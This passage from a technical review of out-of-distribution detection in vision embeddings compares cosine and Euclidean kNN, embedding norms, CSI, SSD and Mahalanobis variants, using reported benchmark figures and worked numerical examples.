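If both vectors have length one, the first two terms are 1 and the last is twice the cosine, so

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

On L2-normalized embeddings, the k-th nearest neighbour is the same by Euclidean distance as by angle, for any k. Euclidean and cosine kNN detectors therefore rank test inputs identically and have the same AUROC. The Gaussian kernel also becomes a function of the cosine alone. The equivalence may not hold for distances to class means, because the mean of several unit vectors has length less than 1 unless they are all identical. It does hold if the detector also normalizes the means.

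Without normalization, cosine and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently. For a test embedding of (1, 0), the Euclidean distance is 2.02 to (3, 0.3) and 0.63 to (0.8, 0.6), so (0.8, 0.6) is closer. But (3, 0.3) is closer in angle, at 5.7 degrees (cosine 0.995) compared with 36.9 degrees (cosine 0.8). Dividing (3, 0.3) by its length brings it within 0.10 of the test embedding, which reverses the Euclidean order. Whether that is an improvement depends on what information the length carried.

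### What the length of an embedding carries

In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, a longer embedding tends to give a more confident prediction. Without bias terms, each class score is the dot product of the embedding and a weight vector, so doubling the embedding doubles every score. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 1, doubling them to 4 and 2 changes the probabilities from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12. Training can therefore lower the loss on a correctly classified image just by making its embedding longer.

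Contrastive losses compare vectors by cosine, which ignores length. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026), a study of contrastive training for retrieval, describes this as an implicit assumption that length carries no information relevant to the task. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that length does carry information. Changing only a vector's length leaves its cosine with every other vector unchanged, so the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to the vector. A perpendicular step of size $s$ always lengthens the vector, from $L$ to $\sqrt{L^2+s^2}$. Vectors in crowded regions receive the most of these steps and grow the most. In a simulation with four classes of unequal size, the frequent classes ended up with longer vectors than the rare ones.

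Draganov and colleagues then trained SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. SimSiam is a related method that learns from matching pairs alone, without wrong candidates. Embeddings of new CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter on average than those of the training images, and embeddings of CIFAR-100 images were much shorter. The same happened with the datasets swapped. A nearest-neighbour classifier was also right more often on images with longer embeddings, and human labellers agreed more on those images.

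The argument from gradients is not a guarantee. A test image never receives an update, so the length of its embedding depends on weights it shares with the training images, and these can also work against growth. Draganov and colleagues saw SimSiam embeddings shrink even without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. They leave open whether anyone can prove a bound that relates length to distance from the training data. Class frequency is also a problem for detection, because if rare classes get short vectors, a detector that treats short vectors as OOD will tend to flag ID inputs from those classes.

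The training loss may affect how much information is lost by discarding vector length. *PACE* (2026) compares contrastive embeddings trained with cosine similarity and with the dot product. After cosine training, vectors of different lengths were mixed in every direction, so length held information that direction did not. Long and short vectors occupied different regions after dot-product training, and direction alone largely predicted length. *PACE* doesn't test OOD detection, but its result suggests that length is most useful as an extra signal after cosine training.

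### CSI: multiplying the cosine by the length

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, use length as evidence. Their basic score for a contrastive encoder is

$$s(x)=\max_m\,\cos\bigl(z(x_m),z(x)\bigr)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert,$$

where z is the output of the projection head and $x_m$ runs over the training images. A high score means ID. An image with a best cosine of 0.9 and a length of 10 scores 9, and one with a best cosine of 0.6 and a length of 20 scores 12, so a long vector can make up for a poor match. The lengths of the training vectors play no part.

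To separate the two factors, Tack and colleagues ran one-class tests, in which one class of a dataset is ID and all its other classes are OOD. AUROC, averaged over the choice of class, was:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 0.901 | 0.866 | 0.832 |
| Length only | 0.927 | 0.877 | 0.886 |
| Cosine times length | 0.933 | 0.888 | 0.893 |

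Length alone was better than the cosine on all three, and it requires no comparison with training images at test time. Adding the cosine to length helped by about a point or less. Normalizing the embeddings would have discarded the better signal in this setting.

Tack and colleagues suspect that the encoder lengthens ID vectors because this easily raises the cosine between two views of an image. If both views move away from the origin while the gap between them stays the same, the angle between them shrinks. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) are 27 degrees apart, but (3, 0) and (3, 0.5) are only 9 degrees apart. The calculation by Draganov and colleagues suggests instead that vectors grow as a by-product of turning, since the loss never rewards length itself. Either way, the difference in length builds up during training, and in the CSI experiments length separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100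 better with more epochs.

The comparison uses an encoder trained with CSI's own objective, which extends SimCLR. CSI treats images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as non-matches for the upright original, so the encoder learns to push them away from it, and an extra layer learns to predict the rotation. On one-class CIFAR-10, plain SimCLR scored 0.879 and the full method 0.943. Treating rotated copies as matches instead lowered the score to 0.765. The method relies on rotated images looking abnormal. On textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made detection worse than plain SimCLR, but adding noise instead of rotating made it better.

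CSI also takes a lot of computation. Yousef and colleagues count 160 passes through the network per test image, because the final score combines all four orientations with the rotation layer's output and averages over many randomly altered copies. Memory is less of a problem. When Tack and colleagues replaced the training embeddings with 1% as many cluster centres, AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 fell only from 0.943 to 0.942.

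### Nearest neighbours on normalized embeddings

Sun and colleagues also observed that ID embeddings are longer than OOD embeddings, but concluded that a detector should discard the length. CSI can use length because its score counts a long vector as evidence for ID. Raw Euclidean distance tends to do the reverse, because long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is moderate. For example, if two ID vectors of length 10 are 60 degrees apart, their Euclidean distance is 10. An OOD vector of length 4 that is 75 degrees from one of them is about 9.8 away from it, so the raw distance ranks the OOD vector as closer despite its larger angle.

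The k-nearest-neighbour detector takes each training image's embedding from the layer before the classifier's output, divides it by its length and stores it. It scales a test image's embedding in the same way, computes its Euclidean distance to every stored vector and uses the k-th smallest distance as the OOD score.

On ImageNet, with a SupCon encoder, normalization lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points to 38.47%, which implies about 99.5% without it. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so the raw distance did worse than chance at this threshold, as one would expect if vector length was pushing the score in the wrong direction.

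Sun and colleagues used a validation procedure from earlier work to choose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 50th neighbour can lie well inside a class. But ImageNet has only roughly 1,000 per class, so the 1,000th neighbour is near the edge of a class or beyond it.

On CIFAR-10, they compared the kNN distance with the Mahalanobis distance for a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy, and with SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector, for one trained with SupCon. FPR95 was:

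| OOD data | Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | Cross-entropy, kNN | SupCon, SSD+ | SupCon, kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 9.24% | 27.97% | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.73% | 18.50% | 6.09% | 1.78% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.02% | 24.68% | 33.60% | 20.06% |
| Textures | 23.21% | 26.74% | 12.98% | 8.09% |
| Places365 | 83.50% | 47.84% | 28.41% | 23.02% |
| Average | 37.94% | 29.15% | 16.52% | 11.07% |

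kNN had the better average after both kinds of training. But after cross-entropy training, the Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on three of the five datasets, SVHN, iSUN and Textures. Its average was worse because of LSUN and Places365, where its FPR95 was 49 and 36 points higher. A user who expected OOD inputs like the house numbers in SVHN would have chosen the Mahalanobis distance based on the same results. The ranking also depends on the evaluation metric. On Textures, kNN had a slightly higher FPR95 but also the higher AUROC, 0.950 against 0.929.

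After SupCon training the result was more consistent, with kNN better on every dataset except SVHN. Changing the encoder also had a larger effect than changing the distance. Going from cross-entropy to SupCon lowered the average by 18 points for kNN and 21 for the Mahalanobis detectors, while switching from Mahalanobis to kNN lowered it by 9 points with cross-entropy and 5 with SupCon.

SupCon with kNN kept its advantage over SSD+ on harder OOD data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its FPR95 was 38.83%, compared with 45.50% for SSD+. On a version of LSUN that Tack and colleagues had rebuilt, the figures were 21.52% and 29.86%. They rebuilt it because faulty resizing had left artefacts in the earlier images, which a detector could pick up from simple pixel statistics alone.

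### Is the Gaussian assumption to blame?

Sun and colleagues attribute kNN's advantage to its lack of assumptions. The Mahalanobis distance suits data that form a Gaussian cloud, so they checked whether each class did, using the Henze–Zirkler test for data in many dimensions. The test rejected the Gaussian hypothesis for every class at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with thousands of images per class, such a test can detect departures too small to matter, and it doesn't measure how much they harm detection. On SVHN and iSUN, the Mahalanobis distance did very well after cross-entropy training, even though the data did not meet its Gaussian assumption.

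ImageNet provides a better case for the explanation, because its 1,000 classes are more varied. With a ResNet-50, average FPR95 over four OOD datasets was:

| Training | Mahalanobis or SSD+ | kNN | kNN with 1% of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.43% | 54.68% | 54.32% |
| SupCon | 63.24% | 38.47% | 39.18% |

The gap after SupCon training was 24.77 points, far larger than on CIFAR-10. After cross-entropy training, kNN also had a lower FPR95 than the scores based on the classifier's outputs, but its AUROC of 0.844 was below the energy score's 0.862. Much of kNN's advantage came from Textures, where its FPR95 was 10.90%, compared with 78.15% on Places.

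The last column shows that kNN can be fast without keeping the whole dataset. With a random 1% of the training images and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, it took 7.04 milliseconds per image, about the same as running the classifier alone. The full search took 10.47 milliseconds and SSD+ took 28.31.

Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th. The projection head's output performed worse than the encoder's on every OOD dataset. Clipping unusually high activations before computing the distance, a technique called ReAct, lowered FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45% after SupCon training.

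A detector that doesn't assume Gaussian features can still perform poorly. The local outlier factor makes no Gaussian assumption and uses nearest neighbours, as the plain kNN distance does, but its FPR95 on the SupCon embeddings of CIFAR-10 was 40.06%, against 11.07% for the kNN distance. The local outlier factor compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, which partly cancels the absolute distance that the kNN score uses.

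Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the score. For n training vectors on the unit sphere in m dimensions, the estimated ID density at z is

$$\hat p_{\text{in}}(z)=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}},$$

where $r_k(z)$ is the kNN distance and c a constant. A larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other. They then assume that OOD embeddings are equally likely to fall anywhere the ID density is low. Under that assumption, the detector makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on the estimated densities.

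The theory depends mostly on this assumption, which near-OOD data violate by lying close to the ID classes. The density estimate is also poor in high dimensions. The bound on its error includes the term $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$. For the CIFAR-10 set-up, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, this term is 0.99, and halving it would take impossibly many images. The theory can explain the good results only if the embeddings effectively occupy far fewer than 512 dimensions, as supervised embeddings tend to.

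### Normalization changes the comparison

The kNN detector in these comparisons uses normalized embeddings, while the standard Mahalanobis method uses raw ones. So the cross-entropy results may reflect normalization as well as the choice of distance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested this by normalizing the embeddings of 44 existing ImageNet models before computing the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. They averaged FPR95 over five OOD datasets:

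| Model | kNN | Mahalanobis, raw | Mahalanobis, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained with SupCon | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |

The normalized Mahalanobis distance was better than kNN on all 44 models, and even the raw version was better on average. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-100, where kNN averaged 50.9% and normalized Mahalanobis averaged 44.1% over eight models, and kNN was marginally better on one ResNet-34.

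The SupCon row suggests that much of the earlier gap came from length. The raw Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5% of the OOD images, no better than guessing, and normalization brought that rate slightly below kNN's. This fits the near-total failure of the raw Euclidean distance on SupCon embeddings. SupCon compares unit vectors during training, so its loss does not control the original lengths that raw distances include. Normalization cannot explain the gap between SSD+ and kNN, because SSD+ already normalizes. The number of centres does not obviously explain it either, since Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class, as Müller and Hein do. The OOD datasets in the two studies overlap only partly, which may account for some of the difference.

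For vision transformers, whether kNN or the Mahalanobis distance performs better depends on the model. Sun and colleagues report that kNN beat the Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B/16 on all four OOD datasets, for example with 39.91% against 70.51% on Textures. On the six models that Müller and Hein list as ViT-B/16, the raw Mahalanobis distance beat kNN three times, once by the wide margin in the table, and lost three times. These six models share an architecture but were trained differently, so it would be unsafe to rank the two distances in general from results on one transformer.

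Müller and Hein also found that OOD vectors are not always shorter than ID ones. In SwinV2-B, length varied widely between ID classes and within them, so a short vector could easily be an ordinary member of one class. Many OOD vectors were short too, and the raw Mahalanobis distance accepted them as ID because it gave small scores to short vectors of either kind. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them. Plain black or single-colour images produce little activity in the network and therefore short embeddings. On 17 sets of such simple synthetic images, the raw distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 sets for SwinV2-B and in 14 for a transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images with text. After normalization, it accepted less than 10% in every set for both models.

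Normalization worsened detection by two to three points for three of the 44 models. Two of these were transformers from the "augreg" family, whose feature vectors already had well-behaved lengths, so dividing by length removed information without correcting a problem.

### Normalizing during training

Yousef and colleagues normalize the encoder's output during contrastive training, before it enters the projection head, rather than discarding length only when scoring. They did this after training SimCLR on single classes of CIFAR-10 and finding that OOD detection peaked within a few hundred epochs and then declined sharply, while a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings remained almost as accurate. The encoder had kept the information, but its ID vectors had spread more evenly over the sphere, so an OOD vector was more likely to have a close ID neighbour.

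Normalizing the encoder's output slowed this spreading, and detection held up for thousands of epochs. The effect was largest when 10% of the training images were really OOD:

| Method | Clean data, before and after | 10% OOD in training, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.863, 0.889 | 0.656, 0.798 |
| SimSiam | 0.895, 0.917 | 0.832, 0.863 |
| BYOL, which also uses no wrong candidates | 0.885, 0.905 | 0.829, 0.853 |

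The figures are AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10. For SimSiam and BYOL, the change includes a second normalization after the projection head. On clean Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, SimSiam's score fell from 0.959 to 0.950 and BYOL's from 0.953 to 0.951, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent in all scenarios.

*BootOOD* avoids the conflict between direction and length by using a separate output for each. Its classifier works as usual, and an auxiliary head produces the vector whose length is the OOD score. Yousef and colleagues use a single embedding and discard its length. They subtract the training mean, rescale each direction by how much the ID data vary along it, as the Mahalanobis distance does, and then take the cosine to the nearest training image.

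## Mahalanobis distance, with one centre or one per class

The Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance in which each direction counts in proportion to how little the reference data vary along it. For an embedding h, a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, its square is

$$d^2(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

The covariance matrix has D perpendicular eigenvectors $v_j$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the data along $v_j$. Written in terms of these directions, the squared distance is

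$$d^2(h)=\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{\bigl(v_j^\top(h-\mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

A detector can therefore subtract the mean, rotate the embedding to align its axes with the eigenvectors, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and take the Euclidean distance. Statisticians call the first three steps whitening.

The rescaling can reverse the order of Euclidean distances. Suppose the variance is 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. A displacement of (3, 0) from the mean is twice as long as one of (0, 1.5), but it is only one standard deviation, while the shorter one is three. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are therefore 3²/9 = 1 and 1.5²/0.25 = 9.

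Most papers use the squared distance as the score, as do the results below, and it ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself. Each direction contributes exactly 1 to the score when averaged over the reference data, so the average score is D, or 512 for an embedding with 512 entries. A direction that doesn't help detect OOD inputs therefore adds as much to this average as one that does.

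### One centre per class

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard version for neural networks. It uses the class labels to compute a mean for each class, and then pools the deviations from those means into one shared covariance:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(h_i-\mu_c)(h_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

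Here $N_c$ is the number of training inputs in class c and N the total. The OOD score is the distance to the nearest class mean,

$$s(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

If every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, Bayes' rule would give exactly the probabilities of a softmax classifier with weights $w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Lee and colleagues concluded from this that a trained softmax classifier's embeddings might be Gaussian within each class, with a shared covariance, which motivated their method. That doesn't follow, since other distributions lead to softmax probabilities too. Their experiment is better support, because assigning each image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the softmax output of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

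Multiplying out the score gives a term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ that is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier turns scores into probabilities. An embedding can therefore move far from all the training data without changing the class probabilities, but its Mahalanobis distance increases because the distance keeps this term.

For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, Lee and colleagues report:

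| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.939 | 45.49% |
| Mahalanobis, altered input | 0.983 | 7.74% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.984 | 8.55% |
| Mahalanobis, both additions | 0.991 | 3.58% |

On its own, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than ODIN, but it did better than ODIN with two additions. Lee and colleagues changed each test image slightly to lower its distance, which separated ID from OOD images more clearly in these experiments. They also combined the distances from several layers in a weighted sum, fitting the weights by logistic regression on validation samples. The 0.991 therefore doesn't measure the distance alone.

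### One centre for all the data

Without labels, a detector can fit one mean and one covariance to the whole training set. This covariance includes the spread both within and between classes, so the detector can miss OOD inputs that lie between classes.

If two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, the overall mean is 0 and the total variance is 1 + 25 = 26. Scored by squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, an OOD point at 0 gets 0 and each class centre gets 25/26, or about 0.96. The detector therefore ranks the OOD point as more typical than either class centre. With one centre per class, the OOD point scores 25 and each class centre scores 0.

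The only direction in this example is the one that separates the classes. An embedding with 512 entries has many others, and an OOD input may be unusual in those. The means of C classes differ in at most C − 1 directions. Once the embeddings are rescaled by the within-class covariance, each remaining direction contributes the same amount to the distance whether there is one centre or one per class.

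If the example has ten more directions, each with variance 1 and no difference between the classes, an average ID input scores about 11 with either one centre or two. If the OOD point at 0 is displaced by 3 in each new direction, its score rises by 90, to 90 with one centre and 115 with two, and either detector catches it easily.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939 with either one centre per class or a single centre. They then split the 512 feature directions by variance. A linear classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine directions with the most variance, the same as with all 512, but only 20.5% using the other 503. Detection worked better with the 503 low-variance directions, where the class-wise distance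 had an AUROC of 0.941, than with the top nine, where it had an AUROC of 0.881.

Labels in scoring made more difference on near-OOD data. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, report these AUROC values for encoders trained with labels:

| ID data | OOD data | One centre | One centre per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.529 | 0.749 |
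| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.838 | 0.885 |

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, detection with a single centre is close to chance. House numbers probably differ from CIFAR photographs in ways unrelated to any class, whereas a photograph of an unfamiliar animal differs mainly in the features that tell classes apart, so it falls between the class centres, as in the one-dimensional example.

Results are less consistent for the version that combines several layers. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted the layer weights on SVHN and tested on LSUN. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the single reference scored 0.767 and the class-wise one 0.434, which is worse than guessing. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the class-wise reference scored higher, at 0.984 compared with 0.930.

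### SSD: one centre without labels

Sehwag and colleagues designed SSD for unlabeled ID data. They train a ResNet-50 with SimCLR's loss, normalize its embeddings, and group them into m clusters with k-means. Each cluster has its own mean and covariance, and the OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

To justify this distance, they measured AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 along one eigenvector at a time. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which dominate the Euclidean distance, separated the two datasets least. Dividing by the eigenvalues keeps these directions from dominating. A plausible reason for the pattern is that ID images vary most along the directions that separate groups of them, so OOD images fall between the groups.

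When Sehwag and colleagues increased the number of clusters, AUROC rose with features from the first three blocks of the network but fell with features from the last block. The last block gave the best detection, so they used a single cluster in all later experiments.

The SSD paper compares SSD with an encoder trained on labels for the same number of epochs, and scores both with the Mahalanobis distance. The last column shows SSD+, which trains the encoder with labels through the SupCon loss. STL-10 contains larger photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 labelled training images.

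| ID data | OOD data | SSD | Supervised encoder | SSD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.553 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.829 | 0.988 | 0.812 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.948 | 0.840 | 0.924 |
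| STL-10 | SVHN | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.969 |
| STL-10 | Textures | 0.858 | 0.755 | 0.858 |

Of the 18 pairs with these three ID datasets, SSD beat the supervised encoder on 13 and tied on two. Its largest deficit was 16 points, on CIFAR-100 against textures. The ImageNet comparison is unusable because two tables in the paper give the results in opposite columns. On textures, one table gives 0.954 for SSD and 0.851 for the supervised encoder, while the other gives 0.854 for SSD and 0.954 for the supervised encoder.

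The supervised baseline on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 also looks weak. Its AUROC was 0.553, even though Sehwag and colleagues chose the better of two scoring methods, one using clusters and the other using the true labels. With class-wise scoring on the same pair, Winkens and colleagues got 0.639 from a cross-entropy encoder, and Ren and colleagues got 0.749, which is higher than SSD's score. The architectures differ, so the experiments together don't establish that the encoder trained without labels was better here.

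The case for SSD is stronger when labels are scarce or crude. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 from STL-10 raised SSD's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.947 to 0.994. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two or five broad groups, the supervised detectors became much worse, but SSD was unaffected because it doesn't use labels.

SSD is sensitive to the temperature in the contrastive loss. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.895 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.716 at 0.01. In one-class tests on CIFAR-10, SSD's average AUROC was 0.900, compared with 0.943 for CSI. For these tests, Sehwag and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1 and added a penalty that pulled all embeddings towards their mean, so that a single class would form a compact group.

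### SSD+: labels in training, one cluster in scoring

Sehwag and colleagues' SSD algorithm computes one mean and one covariance from the whole training set, whether or not labels are available. They report in their appendix that a single cluster was best even for encoders trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as one Gaussian per class, which does not match the SSD paper.

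It is unclear whether Sun and colleagues misdescribed SSD+ or ran a class-wise variant of it. If they ran the published method, nearest neighbours may have done better partly because SSD+ uses a single centre, whereas a nearest-neighbour score can handle gaps between classes.

The single cluster's advantage over the labels is surprising because SupCon produces tight, separate classes, and a single Gaussian covers the gaps between them. The covariance may explain it. SSD's formula gives each cluster its own covariance, whereas Lee and colleagues share one among all classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and a ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries, so a separate covariance for each class could not be inverted without some correction. If Sehwag and colleagues used this formula with the labels, they compared one well-estimated covariance with many poorly estimated ones. Class means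 with a shared covariance would be a fairer test of whether labels help in scoring.

In its main comparison with other supervised detectors, the paper lists an AUROC of 0.783 for SSD+ on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, but this result uses the softmax probabilities of a small classifier trained on the embeddings. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 0.721 in the text and 0.710 in the appendix, so training with labels added only one to three points to SSD's 0.696 on this pair. Over the four CIFAR and SVHN pairs, SSD+ averages 0.924 with the softmax result, above the 0.916 of Winkens and colleagues, and about 0.91 with the Mahalanobis result, slightly below it.

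On STL-10, with 500 labelled images per class, training with labels (SSD+) did no better than training without them (SSD) on textures, and did worse on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million separate entries. When there are fewer embeddings than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and the formula divides by zero. Having more embeddings than dimensions removes that problem but still leaves large errors in the estimates. For example, if the true variance were 1 in all 2,048 directions, the variances estimated from 5,000 Gaussian embeddings would range from about 0.13 to 2.7, by the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices. Dividing by 0.13 instead of 1 makes a direction count almost eight times too much. With 50,000 embeddings, the range would be about 0.64 to 1.4.

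This is the practical argument for sharing one covariance among all classes, even if their true covariances differ. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, tested whether the covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes differ in the embeddings of a ViT-B/16. They differed by more than sampling error alone would explain. Some classes were also wider than average in nearly every direction, and others narrower. A detector with a shared covariance will flag too many members of the wide classes and accept too many out-of-distribution inputs near the narrow ones.

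Linderman and colleagues propose a compromise in which each class has its own covariance, but a prior pulls it towards the shared one with a strength estimated from the data. Full covariance matrices still overfitted in high dimensions, so they also tried versions that estimate only the variance along each axis. They found the approach most useful when classes have different covariances and few examples.

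Shrinkage is a simpler correction, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{D}\,I.$$

Shrinkage moves every variance towards the average variance. In the opening example, the variances 9 and 0.25 have an average of 4.625, and α = 0.1 changes them to 8.56 and 0.69. The score of the displacement (0, 1.5) then falls from 9 to 3.3, while that of (3, 0) hardly changes. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator chooses the α that minimizes the expected squared error of the matrix. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) considers such estimators for recognizing requests that a dialogue system can't handle, with as few as five training examples per type of request.

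*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to a shared covariance. It computes class means using the classes the detector predicts for its own training images, so scoring uses no true labels. The class structure still depends on labels indirectly, because the detector was trained with them.

A detector can also drop the low-variance directions. *ReMaD* (2026) does so because the Mahalanobis distance can magnify noise in them. It keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, or 95% if the variance is spread over a long tail of directions. This is risky on data like Kamoi and Kobayashi's, where low-variance directions carried most of the OOD signal. By contrast, if the useful signal lies in high-variance directions, whitening weakens it, and *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports limits on how much shrinkage can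 restore it.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance for each test input instead. With a ResNet-18, this raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 0.688 to 0.798.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues argue that the class-wise distance fails on near-OOD data because uninformative directions outweigh the useful ones. They illustrate this with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. In the first dimension, two ID classes have centres at −1 and 1, and OOD points lie around −3 and 3. The other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for all points. The standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension.

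In the first dimension, an OOD point is eight standard deviations from the nearest class centre, which adds 64 to its score. The other dimensions add about 1,023 to every score, ID or OOD, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation hides much of the difference between the groups, so the AUROC was 0.831 even though the first dimension alone separates them perfectly.

The remedy is to subtract the single-reference distance from the class-wise one:

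$$s_{\text{rel}}(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\;-\;(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the ID data. The score compares how well an input fits its best class with how well it fits the whole dataset, and it has no constants to tune. In dimensions where the classes don't differ, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. AUROC in the simulation rose to 1.000.

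Ren and colleagues found a similar division in the embeddings of a network trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images were further away than ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance and about equally far in the rest. Subtracting the overall distance reduced the contribution of the rest to almost zero. Using only the highest-variance directions worked nearly as well, with a peak AUROC of 0.797 at 76 directions, but required choosing how many directions to use.

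Ren and colleagues found the useful signal in the high-variance directions, while Sehwag and colleagues and Kamoi and Kobayashi found it in the low-variance ones. The studies differ in their encoders, in their dataset pairs and in whether the covariance includes differences between classes, so all three findings may be correct. A user therefore can't tell which directions to trust from the eigenvalues of the ID data alone.

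For networks trained from scratch, AUROC was:

| ID and OOD data | Class-wise | Relative | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA of 10 known vs 60 other classes of bacteria | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

The relative distance was better on all three, though it only slightly outperformed the softmax baseline on the image data. It was also more stable during training. On the DNA task, the AUROC of the class-wise distance fell from 0.662 after 50,000 steps to 0.531 after 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

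The subtraction has a cost. Since the class-wise and single references agree in all but C − 1 of the rescaled directions, the relative distance discards everything that happens in the others. In the earlier example, with one direction that separates the classes and ten that don't, the scores are:

| Input | One centre | One per class | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class centre | 0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |
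| Midway between the classes | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Class centre, but displaced by 3 in the ten other directions | 90.96 | 90 | −0.96 |

The distance to a single centre misses inputs that lie between the classes. The relative distance misses inputs that are displaced from the training data in directions irrelevant to classification, so it should work poorly on an OOD set such as SVHN, which differs in those directions.

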